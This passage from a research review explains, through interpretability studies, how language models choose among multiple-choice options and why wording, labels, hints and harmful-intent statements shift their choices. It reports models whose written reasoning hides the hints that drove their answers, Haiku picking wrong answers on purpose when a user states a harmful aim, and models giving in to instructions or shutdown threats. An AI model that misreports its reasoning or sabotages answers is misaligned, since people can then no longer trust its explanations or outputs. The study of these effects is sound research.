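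The researchers also used *activation patching*, which means saving activations from one run of a model and inserting them into another. They patched the part of the activations that the winner probe reads. This had almost no effect on the output when done at the end of the list, but a strong effect at the final bracket. So the winner can be read from the activations early, but that part of the early activations does not control the letter by itself.

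### Attending to the favoured option

An attention head at the end of the prompt has to give some earlier positions more weight than others. It computes a query vector from the residual stream at the last position and a key vector from the residual stream at each earlier one. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention score between the last position and an earlier one is

score = xᵀWy

where x and y are the residual streams at the last and the earlier position, and W is a matrix that the head learned in training. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight.

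If x is a sum of features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and y is a sum of features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ, multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ)

plus terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features leave out. Each term in the sum is the product of one query feature and one key feature, so researchers can list the largest products and see why the head attended where it did.

In the attention heads that carried the answer to the World War II question, the key-side "correct answer" feature interacted notably with two query-side terms, a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and the constant bias. The heads therefore attend somewhat to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt calls for an option.

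As an invented example, suppose each unit of the "correct answer" feature adds 1.0 to the score through the first product and 0.4 through the second. If the feature has a strength of 3 on 1945 and 0.5 on the other two years, the scores are 4.2, 0.7 and 0.7. 1945 then gets 94% of the attention that goes to the options, and the other two years get 3% each.

To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens for 1945, and in further runs also added them to the tokens for 1776 or 1865. They changed only the keys of the relevant heads. Haiku's answer changed with the features, although the question and the listed years stayed the same. If something else put the features on 1776, a model that can produce the right year could still pick A.

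A patching experiment in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* is much the same test in open models. It changed only a single number at the options' line breaks, the probe's reading of correctness, giving a wrong option the high value and the right option the low one. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, this moved the score of the wrong option's letter 75 to 87% of the way to the score it had when that option was correct. In Qwen3 8B, it moved the score only 38 to 45% of the way, so this number is only part of what determines the letter's score in that model.

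Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found models failing at this step. They took factual questions that a model answered correctly, added a passage arguing for a wrong option, and kept the cases where the model switched to that option. In Llama 3 8B, one attention head out of 1,024 had by far the largest influence. Restoring only this head's original attention pattern raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points for restoring its entire output. Most of the head's contribution to the error therefore came from where it attended, and little from what it copied.

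The head attended mainly to the line breaks that end the options. A single number in the activations at those line breaks largely determined which option received the most attention, and raising it for any option made the model pick that option more often. Sun and colleagues found similar heads in Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

These heads also affect the answer when a change is justified. In each of 500 pairs of prompts, one prompt included extra context that properly settled a question whose answer had been "cannot be determined". Patching the main head's output from the informed prompt into the uninformed one produced the newly correct answer in 45% of pairs for Llama and 47% for Gemma, but only 6% for Qwen. Context unrelated to the facts, such as a stated harmful purpose, might act on the same heads.

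In *HeadVis*, a later Anthropic study, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) returned to the answer-selection head in Haiku and collected the passages of ordinary text on which it was most active. None was a multiple-choice question. In the examples they analysed, including a dialogue and a piece of sentiment classification, the keys carried features for content relevant at that point, and the head copied what the model had stored there. Option choice looks like one use of a more general mechanism, although the researchers say they are far from a complete description of it.

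*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes "select-and-copy" attention heads, which choose an option by its meaning and copy its label. These heads can favor the correct option even when the model outputs another, and the paper uses their query and key vectors to recover correct answers that the output misses. The heads can also spread their attention too evenly across the labels. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared sets of option labels on questions about images. In the sets with higher accuracy, copying heads showed a wider gap in attention between the most attended label and the runner-up. This is only a correlation, so the sharper attention may not be the cause of the better scores.

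### Copying the label to the output

Lieberum and colleagues worked backwards from the output of Chinchilla 70B. Each of its 80 layers has 64 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component that processes each position separately. Of these 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the correct letter, and patching those 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

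They included the *correct letter heads*, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise the score of that letter. The label's position cannot carry information about whether its option is correct, since the option's text comes after it, so that information has to arrive through the query. Other heads, the *content gatherers*, attend to the last tokens of the correct option's text and bring information to the end of the prompt, where it shapes the query of the correct letter heads. In the World War II example, a content gatherer would attend to 1945 and a correct letter head to B. Sun and colleagues regard the heads they found as closer to content gatherers, because those heads also attend to the end of an option rather than its label.

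Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without any loss on ordinary questions. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters, and each cluster's position seemed to encode something like "second item in the list". That description no longer fit when the labels changed. With random capital letters, patching the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and these heads attended very little to the labels. A model can evidently have a mechanism that works well for A to D but transfers poorly to other symbols, so it could compute the answer, select the right option and still output the wrong symbol.

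In Olmo 7B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the selection to a single attention head in layer 24 of 32. Later layers, mainly 26, 27 and 29, turned the selection into a high score for one letter. In those layers, attention heads distinguished between the letters, while the MLPs raised the scores of all four about equally.

When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate activations first favoured A, B, C or D, although the prompt did not use those labels. They switched abruptly to the right symbol at layer 29, which left only three layers to correct a mistake. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23 of 28. The researchers suggest that in Olmo, layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 the symbol printed there. Their analysis covers only questions that the models answered correctly, so it does not measure how often this step fails.

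### The dispute over the "correct answer" feature

*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a forum post, argues that models cannot choose mainly by using a feature that marks each option as correct or incorrect. Its first argument is a thought experiment in which a model must pick the winner of two rock-paper-scissors hands, listed as options after the question. If the first option is rock, the model cannot yet have marked it as correct or incorrect when it reaches the end of that option, because the result depends on whether the second is paper or scissors.

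The second argument comes from an experiment that put the question after the options. In this order, the model processes the options before the question, so they generally can't carry a "correct answer" feature. Some models still do well. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% of a set of school science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first.

For this model and two smaller ones, the post lists the attention heads that together supply 80% of the direct effect on the correct letter. The lists were nearly identical whether the question or the options came first, with the same heads in the same order at the top. The heads cannot use a "correct answer" feature when the options come first, so the post concludes that they probably do not mainly rely on it when the question comes first either.

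The post acknowledges limits to this inference. The experiments covered only Llama 3 models, and a model could still use such a feature in particular cases or to assist another mechanism. A list of direct effects also gives an incomplete picture of a circuit, because the feature might act indirectly or through the same heads.

The post compared heads only for pairs of model and question set with at least 90% accuracy in both layouts, which leaves out the cases where the layout mattered most. Putting the options first lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 91.6% to 55.2% on one of the post's four question sets. On one set, the same change raised the instruction-tuned version's accuracy from 41.8% to 74.8%.

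The most important point is probably that the lists rank heads by direct effect. Correct letter heads have to write a letter in either layout, so it is unsurprising that the same ones appear on both lists. The layouts could still differ in how those heads receive the information about which letter to write. In Chinchilla, the most prominent content gatherer acted through other heads, so it had a large total effect on the answer but a small direct one. Ranking by direct effect understates the importance of such heads.

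In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier part of the process in Llama 3.3 70B. A typical prompt listed a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen and asked for the fruit. When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads, called "filter heads", encoded the criterion ("is this a fruit?") in their queries at the end of the prompt and compared it with the meaning of each item. When the researchers copied those queries into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list, the model picked the fruit from that list in 86% of cases. In a version with lettered options, disabling 45 filter heads cut accuracy from 100% to 0.4%, while disabling 45 random heads had no effect.

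Copying the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. The model had apparently checked each item as it read it and stored a flag on the ones that matched. To remove these flags, the researchers replaced each item's activations with activations for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first but stayed at 96% with the question last. In another experiment, they added the flag to an item that matched neither of the two questions they were combining, and the model selected that item when the question came first.

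The model scored 99.3% in both layouts without any interventions, so equal accuracy is no evidence that the mechanism is the same. The model also doesn't rely purely on one mechanism in either layout. Accuracy without flags was still well above chance when the question came first, and queries taken from question-first prompts worked 40% of the time when the researchers inserted them into question-last prompts. The filter heads evidently still carried some of the criterion.

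The two accounts are therefore mostly compatible. Experiments on Haiku and both Llama models indicate that when the question comes first, models can mark an option as correct while reading it, and that this mark influences the choice. When the options come first, models can choose by comparing the question with the stored content of each option. Many of the same heads can produce the letter in both cases. The post is right that a "correct answer" feature is not the only mechanism, but its matching lists of heads don't show that the feature is unimportant in ordinary question-first prompts.

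Lieberum and colleagues found no general "correct" signal in Chinchilla's correct letter heads, which is also consistent with this account. They looked in the keys at the labels, whereas Kamath and colleagues found their signal on the text of the answers, where the model has already read the option.

The rock-paper-scissors case can still fit this scheme. The model cannot judge the first hand before reading the second, but it can judge the second, and with only two options that judgment determines the answer. Questions that compare many options, such as which of five rivers is the longest, are harder to fit because a later option can overturn the verdict on an earlier one. The flag experiments by Sen Sharma and colleagues do not cover such comparisons. They used unlettered lists and simple categories such as fruit and vehicles, where the model can judge each item on its own.

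## How wording and layout change the choice

A prompt can interfere with how a model matches an option's content to its letter without changing any fact in the question. Researchers measure this effect by changing one thing in the prompt, keeping the question and options the same, and recording how much the model's choices change. Most of these studies collect only option choices, so they show how unstable a choice is but rarely whether the model could have given the right answer in its own words.

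### Labels and order

Moving the correct option from A to D changes both its letter and its place in the list, so the result can be affected by *label bias* (a preference for a particular letter, whichever option it marks), *position bias* (a preference for a particular place in the list, whichever letter is there), or both.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the combined effect by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. The early model Llama 30B scored 68.2% when the correct answers were at A and 41.2% when they were at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 74.2% at C to 60.9% at D.

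Two further tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo separated its bias towards certain letters from its bias towards certain places in the list. The researchers measured its accuracy separately for questions with the answer at A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. This was 5.5 points with the ordinary prompt. Shuffling the letters, so that B could mark any place in the list, barely changed it (5.1). It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. The letters therefore caused most of the bias in this model. Several other models, including Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, still clearly preferred certain places without the letters.

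Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so Zheng and colleagues kept them and corrected the probabilities instead. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two quantities, rescaled so that the letters add up to one:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) × belief(option marked by letter i)

The prior is how much the model favours a letter regardless of the option it marks, and the belief is how much it favours an option regardless of its letter. To estimate the prior, the researchers ask a question several times and rotate the options so that every option appears once at every letter. Each letter is therefore paired with the same set of beliefs. If the assumption holds, any difference between the letters' geometric means must come from the prior.

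In an invented example with two options labeled A and B, a model gives label A a probability of 78% when A marks the option it believes is correct and 39% when A marks the other option. Label B gets 61% when it marks the believed option and 22% when it marks the other. The geometric means are 55% for A and 37% for B, a ratio of about 3 to 2, so the model's prior over the labels is about 60% for A and 40% for B.

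PriDe estimates the model's prior for each option letter on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, without needing an answer key. It then divides the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by that prior. In the Australian example from the first section, the model gave 53% to A (Sydney), 4% to B, 40% to C (Canberra) and 3% to D. Suppose its prior is 40% for A and 20% for each other letter. Dividing gives 1.33, 0.20, 2.00 and 0.15, which rescale to 36%, 5%, 54% and 4%, so the corrected choice is Canberra.

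Real models fit this assumption only partly. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) applied PriDe to 41 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, accuracy depended on which letter labeled the correct answer, with an average gap of 16.7 points between the best and worst letters. PriDe reduced this gap to 9.6 points but raised overall accuracy by only half a point. It hardly changed the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the model picks a different option when the options are rotated.

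An exact identity explains how the range can shrink while the flip rate stays put. If a model sticks to one option through all the rotations, it picks each letter once, whether that option is right or wrong. Only questions that flip can make the letter counts uneven, so

unevenness of the letter counts = flip rate × lean of the flipping answers

where both the unevenness and the lean are standard deviations across the letters. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a mild lean can look as biased as one that flips on 10% with a lean four times as strong. PriDe mostly reduces the lean. The answers still change with the order, but fewer of them pile up on one letter.

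Ok and colleagues also tested a way to reduce flips. They gave the model each question with the options in one order and in reverse, multiplied each option's two probabilities, and picked the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. However, the share of questions on which the model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added consistency came from repeated errors.

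The choice flips mostly when the two leading options have similar probabilities, like Sydney and Canberra in the example, so label bias is a poor explanation for a confident wrong choice.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on newer models. They kept the letters in alphabetical order, so their figures combine the two biases. The table shows how many percentage points MMLU accuracy differed between the best and worst letter for the correct answer. None of these models used an extended reasoning mode.

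| Model | Asked for the letter directly | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The first column supports this only loosely, since Qwen3 235B has nearly twice the range of Qwen3 8B. The benefit of writing out step-by-step working is clearer, at least in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's range was 20.8 points even with it.

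High accuracy also limits how much bias a test can detect. Each question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so a model that is right 95% of the time across four rotations can flip on at most 20% of questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that tested four commercial models with the options in every possible order. The study could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

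Researchers can also keep the options in the same order and replace their letters with other symbols. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) did this with five open models from 2023 and 2024. On reading questions from middle-school exams, Mistral 7B scored 80.4% with A to D and 54.5% with i to iv. So on at least a quarter of the questions, it chose correctly with letters but incorrectly with Roman numerals. Only the symbols had changed, so the most likely cause is a failure of symbol binding, which is matching each option to its symbol.

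This was the largest gap in the study; the average was about 10 points. Llama 3 8B varied by less than 2 points on MMLU but by 13 on the middle-school questions, so stability on one test may not carry over to another. Llama 2 7B and 70B did slightly better on those questions with the symbols x1 to x4 than with A to D. Yang and colleagues traced part of the sensitivity in Llama 2 7B to a few attention heads that attend almost entirely to the symbols. The model's accuracy rose slightly when they switched those heads off.

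### Room to write

Letting a model write before it chooses can matter far more than the labels. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on several benchmarks with options and no written working, and on three of them without options as well. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Option choice | Free answer |
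|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8 | 91.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 41.7 |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 89.7 |

If both tests used the same questions, at least 43.8% of the GSM8K questions were mismatches. But the list of options may not be the cause, because the letter-only prompt also took away the written working. A model that answers a word problem freely can write down each intermediate result and build on it, while a model given a letter-only prompt has to finish the arithmetic before it outputs any tokens.

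TruthfulQA questions need little working, so models lose less under the letter-only prompt, and the option list shows them the true statement. Some of the option score may also come from how the options are worded. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a simple decision tree that scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without using the questions.

Separating the two changes requires varying the working while keeping the answer format fixed. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking Inertia* with Qwen3 models of three sizes and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They first switched off the models' built-in thinking mode, but the models could still write working in the reply. They then told the models to give the final answer directly without any reasoning. In the strictest condition, the researchers started the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an open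 answer box, so that the answer had to come first. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Thinking mode off | Told to give only the answer | Reply starts with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU, MMLU-Pro) | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

Forcing the answer to come first lowered scores on the open mathematics problems by 51 points. A loss that large could explain all of Qwen2.5 7B's contrast on GSM8K, even if the options did no harm. Part of the loss comes from the scoring, though, because only the first box counted, and models sometimes left it empty or corrected themselves afterwards.

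Lei and colleagues also kept the questions fixed and changed only the answer format. They gave Qwen3 32B questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with thinking mode off but written working allowed. The model scored 77.8% with the options and 52.6% without them. It showed its working in 87% of responses with options and 90% of those without, so a difference in working is unlikely to explain the gap. Blind guessing among four options would add at most about 12 of the 25 points. The options therefore help the model considerably when it can write out its working in both formats, which is the reverse of the GSM8K contrast.

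A model asked for only the letter may still write out its reasoning. With thinking mode off, 46% of multiple-choice responses contained explicit reasoning, according to a language model acting as judge. A strict instruction reduced this to 5%, but 62% of responses to the open mathematics problems still contained reasoning. Researchers who want to measure choices made without written reasoning should check the replies for it or read the first-token probabilities.

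When a model does reason, it also matters whether it has seen the options yet. Raman and colleagues compared three procedures on 25 open models:

- the model sees the options, reasons and chooses;
- the model reasons and answers freely;
- the model reasons without the options, then sees them and matches its answer to one.

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher under the first procedure than under the second. Guessing does not explain the whole gap, since reasoning models still tended to do better with options after the researchers credited their free answers with the points expected from guessing. Reasoning models simply picked the listed value closest to their own result in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without.

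The third procedure is a stricter comparison. Qwen3 models reasoned without seeing the options, then matched their answer to an option with thinking mode off. The researchers counted a question as correct if either the initial answer or the matched letter was right. The Qwen3 models still scored higher when they could see the options while reasoning, as did the three largest models without a reasoning mode.

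Raman and colleagues call this exploiting the test. Their evidence shows that the models use the options, but "exploiting" may be too harsh. A model could be eliminating options by superficial cues or substituting each listed value into an equation, which is a sound way to solve a problem. Accuracy alone doesn't show which. Small models tended to do worse with options than without, which the researchers attribute to difficult distractors. Mismatches may therefore be more common in small models, even when they can write out their working.

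### Being made to choose

When none of the options is right, a model should reject them all. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether an instruction to choose anyway stops models from doing so. The study scored 67,221 responses from 11 models to 291 tasks. Of these tasks, 133 require the model to recognise which questions are unanswerable, 33 to ask for clarification, and 125 to find errors in a draft solution.

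For the first group, the instruction told the model to answer every question with a letter from A to D, and not to refuse or claim insufficient information. Kumar combined such instructions with a system message, which is text that the model receives before the user's question. The message was either harmless or threatened the model, for example with shutdown or replacement. The six conditions were:

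| Condition | System message | Instruction to comply | Prompted scratchpad for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | None |
| Length control | None | No | Neutral wording |
| Threat | Threat | No | Wording taken from Anthropic |
| Threat, reworded scratchpad | Threat | No | Neutral wording |
| Threat and instruction | Threat | Yes | None |
| Instruction without threat | Harmless | Yes | None |

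The length control had no significant effect on 10 of the 11 models, and the threat without the instruction had almost no effect beyond that of the length control. When Kumar combined the threat with the instruction, accuracy fell by 12 to 30 points in eight models. When the harmless message replaced the threat, accuracy fell by 6 to 27 points in the same eight models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest drop under the threat and the instruction. Its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on answerable ones rose by about a point. Across all the tasks, the instruction lowered V4 Pro's accuracy by 9.3 points with the harmless message and 30.2 points with the threat, so the threat greatly amplified the instruction's effect but could not produce it alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, losing 26.9 points with the harmless message and 16.2 with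 the threat.

The two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, lost less than 3 points overall in either condition, and neither loss was statistically significant. But on tasks where they should have asked for clarification, the threat and the instruction together lowered Sonnet's score by 20 points and Haiku's by 14, although there were only 33 such tasks, which each model attempted three times. Kumar credits Anthropic's alignment training for the overall resistance. A difference in ability is an unlikely explanation, because Sonnet and Gemini had almost the same baseline accuracy. But two models from one developer are not enough to show which part of the training made the difference.

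Kumar interprets the drops as a collapse in the models' ability to judge what they know. A simpler reading is that the models followed an instruction that forbade the only correct response, and the scoring counted following it as an error. For the draft solutions, the instruction also stated that the solution was correct and told the model not to claim otherwise. V4 Pro's steady accuracy on answerable questions fits this reading well.

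A model would output a letter here whether or not it had detected that the question was unanswerable. One could distinguish these cases by asking the model afterwards, without the instruction, whether the question had an answer. Kumar did not run this test, so the results establish a change in behaviour but not a loss of judgement. They are also not mismatches in the usual sense, because there was no correct option.

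An earlier study supports the obedience reading. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to respond only with A or B. The researchers either warned the models that the correct answer might be missing, said nothing about it, or told them to choose even if both options were wrong. A response counted as correct if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the true sum. In the control, one option was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

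| Model | Control | Warned | No comment | Told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, before alignment | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, after alignment | 89.1 | 53 | 16 | 16 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never rejected the options until a one-sentence warning was added, and then it did so almost every time. It could evidently detect that the correct sum was missing, but without the warning it usually chose a letter anyway. In another test, the answer options for the additions were unrelated nouns such as "chair", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently picked one. A model that gives "chair" as a sum is more likely to be following the format than to have miscalculated.

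Llama 3.1 405B averaged 80% across six versions of the instruction to reply with a letter, compared with 42.5% for the original wording. Dropping the instruction or allowing written reasoning also raised scores.

Góral and colleagues suggest that alignment, the training that makes models helpful and safe, can weaken critical judgement. Their comparison of Qwen2-Math versions is consistent with this, but a model without that training may also be bad at following instructions, and it gets credit if it ignores "respond solely with A or B" and writes the true sum. The third family they tested shows that the effect is not inevitable. In the no-comment condition, DeepSeekMath 7B scored 92% before alignment, 12% after instruction tuning, and 100% after further training on human preferences.

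People can also follow the format and pick an option when none is correct. The researchers gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and 3 without a correct option. Fourteen volunteers spotted none of the three, and the other 36 spotted 2.8 on average. These figures do not match the paper's statement that over 80% of participants struggled with these questions.

Obedience cannot explain every failure to reject the options, because models also fail when the list includes a way to decline, which they could choose without disobeying. In one of Raman and colleagues' tests, "No other option is correct" was sometimes the right answer, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it in only 58% of those cases. In Park and colleagues' two BBQ sets, about half of the questions require the option "undetermined", but Llama 3.1 8B picked it only 13 to 27% of the time.

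### Hints towards a wrong option

A hint suggests which option to pick without changing the question or the options. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested the effect of hints on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 across 13 reasoning tasks, letting the models write out their reasoning before choosing. In one version, the user mentioned a wrong answer as a guess. In another, the worked examples at the start of the prompt all had A as the correct answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, and the models almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations.

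The explanations changed to fit the new choice. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a hint, it wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football and chose "plausible". When the worked examples favoured option A, which was "implausible" for this question, it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and chose A.

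When a hint in the prompt leads a model to a wrong choice and an explanation that supports it, counting contradictions within single responses would miss the error. Comparing the choice with a free answer from a separate prompt would catch it, but only if that prompt left out the hint. The mismatch would then come from the hint rather than the answer format. To measure the effect of the format, researchers need to put the hint in both prompts or in neither.

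Reasoning models still leave hints out of their explanations. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When a hint had changed the model's choice, Claude acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Worked examples may also give hints by accident. When Li and colleagues added five examples from a published set to their direct-answer prompt, the gap between the best and worst letter for Qwen3 1.7B grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points. They suspect that the correct answers in such examples are unevenly spread over the letters. The gap also grew for DeepSeek V3.2, from 1.6 to 10.1 points, but shrank for GPT-5.2, from 3.6 to 2.2.

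## Wrong choices when the prompt states a harmful purpose

A model can pick the wrong option on a question it normally answers correctly if the user states a harmful aim before asking. Researchers call this harm pressure. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In an invented example, a user writes "I want to poison my neighbour's dog" and then asks which food is toxic to dogs, (A) carrots or (B) chocolate. The model answers A, although it answers B when the first sentence is left out.

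The study used 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 62 of the 129 (48.1%) with them. The base model, which has not had the training that turns it into an assistant, scored 100% even with the statements. The errors therefore depend on something assistant training added or brought out. Goel and colleagues leave open whether this training created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations.

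The work comes from Anthropic, which develops Haiku, and covers only that model. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Outside researchers cannot repeat the internal measurements because Haiku's weights are not public.

Faulty answer keys are a known problem in this kind of test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) checked a similar dataset of answers from Llama 3.3 70B using a model that does not refuse harmful questions. That model disagreed with 34% of the labels on answers the dataset counted as lies and 13% of the labels on answers it counted as honest. Such errors can't explain Haiku's result, because 67 of its choices changed when the statement was added, and that count doesn't depend on the key.

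### Belief, late reversal or attention

One possibility is that stating a harmful purpose changes which answer the model treats as true. Prompts sometimes seem to change a model's beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in a system message that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped less plausible roles as soon as a user told it to stop roleplaying.

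To test this explanation in Haiku, Goel and colleagues used the "correct answer" feature as a stand-in for belief. Under harm pressure, the feature's total activation on the correct option fell, but it was still higher than on the wrong option in about 93% of cases, or about 120 questions. Haiku chose correctly on only 62 questions, so on at least 58 it picked the wrong option even though the feature was more active on the correct one. The researchers left the other 7% of cases for future work.

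The feature is a reasonable stand-in for Haiku's belief, because Kamath and colleagues had changed the model's answer by changing the feature. But it may not capture all the model's information about the answer. The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* gives evidence that Llama models can answer multiple-choice questions well without such a feature. The Haiku errors are also not strictly mismatches, because the study compares option choices with each other and with activations, not with free answers.

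The model might also select the right option, then reverse the choice just before the output. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found something similar in models given worked examples with false labels. The false examples lowered accuracy only late in the computation, and removing five attention heads reduced the effect by about a third on a dataset of financial phrases.

When the prompt stated a harmful purpose, Haiku's answer-selection heads, which attend to the favoured option and carry its label forward, frequently attended more to the wrong option than to the correct one. If a later component had reversed the choice, these heads would still have attended mainly to the correct option. The error was therefore already present in the attention step.

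Goel and colleagues then looked for what was disturbing these heads. In particular, they looked for negative interactions between query features at the end of the prompt and key features on the options. These interactions lower the attention an option gets.

In ordinary text, one query-side feature is active when a model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers named it "refuse and redirect". On the answer-selection heads, it interacted negatively with key-side "harm detection" features, which are active on harmful phrases. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and the "correct answer" feature was negligible.

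The "correct answer" feature still had its usual positive interaction with a feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question. The two effects competed, so the options received similar attention, and the wrong one often received slightly more.

This explanation may be incomplete. Kamath and colleagues note that their method cannot automatically find the important negative interactions, so researchers have to look for them by hand and could miss some.

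### What the interventions restored

The researchers tested the explanation with activation steering. The scores here are invented to illustrate what each change should do. Suppose the "correct answer" feature gives the right option a score of 3.0 and the wrong one 0.5. Suppose also that harm features have a strength of 3.0 on the right option and 0.3 on the wrong one, and that each unit of harm strength subtracts 1.0 from an option's score while "refuse and redirect" is active. The last column of the table gives Haiku's measured accuracy.

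| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Haiku's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 3.0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Harmful purpose stated | 0.0 | 0.2 | 48.1% |
| "Refuse and redirect" reduced | 3.0 | 0.5 | 93% |
| Harm feature raised to 3.0 on the wrong option | 0.0 | −2.5 | 81% |
| Harm feature lowered to 0.3 on the right option | 2.7 | 0.2 | No consistent recovery |

Reducing the "refuse and redirect" feature gives the strongest evidence. This change adds no information about which option is right, so the recovery to 93% must draw on what the model had already worked out. Applying the change only to the query side of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, and attention moved back towards the correct option. This is good evidence that the feature causes wrong choices by redirecting attention.

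The 7% of questions that stayed wrong might be the same 7% on which the "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option. The equal percentages don't establish this, but comparing the two sets of questions would be easy.

The 81% result is weaker evidence. The researchers had to know which option was wrong to make it look more harmful. With only two options, driving attention away from one leaves only the other. The experiment shows that a harm feature can repel attention, but a strong artificial signal might do this even if the model normally relies on other signals.

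With the invented scores, lowering the harm feature on the right option should work as well as the other two changes, because all three put the right option 2.5 points ahead. In Haiku, however, it did not reliably correct the choice. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may build up its assessment of harm over many layers and several features. Removing one feature would then leave the others in place, whereas adding one to the wrong option could be enough to repel attention. Consistent with this, steering the harm feature required changes in more and earlier layers than steering "refuse and redirect".

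The features that the researchers identified also do not account for all of the activations, and the remainder interacts with "refuse and redirect" in ways they have not fully described. So they have found a feature that causes most of the errors, but have not fully explained what it responds to on the correct option.

### What a score near chance implies

A model that could identify every correct answer and always chose the other option would score 0%. Haiku's 48.1% is consistent with guessing, since random guesses on 129 two-option questions would score between about 41% and 59% in 95% of cases.

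The score has at least two possible explanations. The harmful statement may have disrupted the choice on nearly every question, leaving about half of the choices right by chance. Or it may have made Haiku reliably pick the wrong option on 67 questions and had no effect on the other 62. The accuracy alone is consistent with both explanations, but the similar attention to both options fits the first better.

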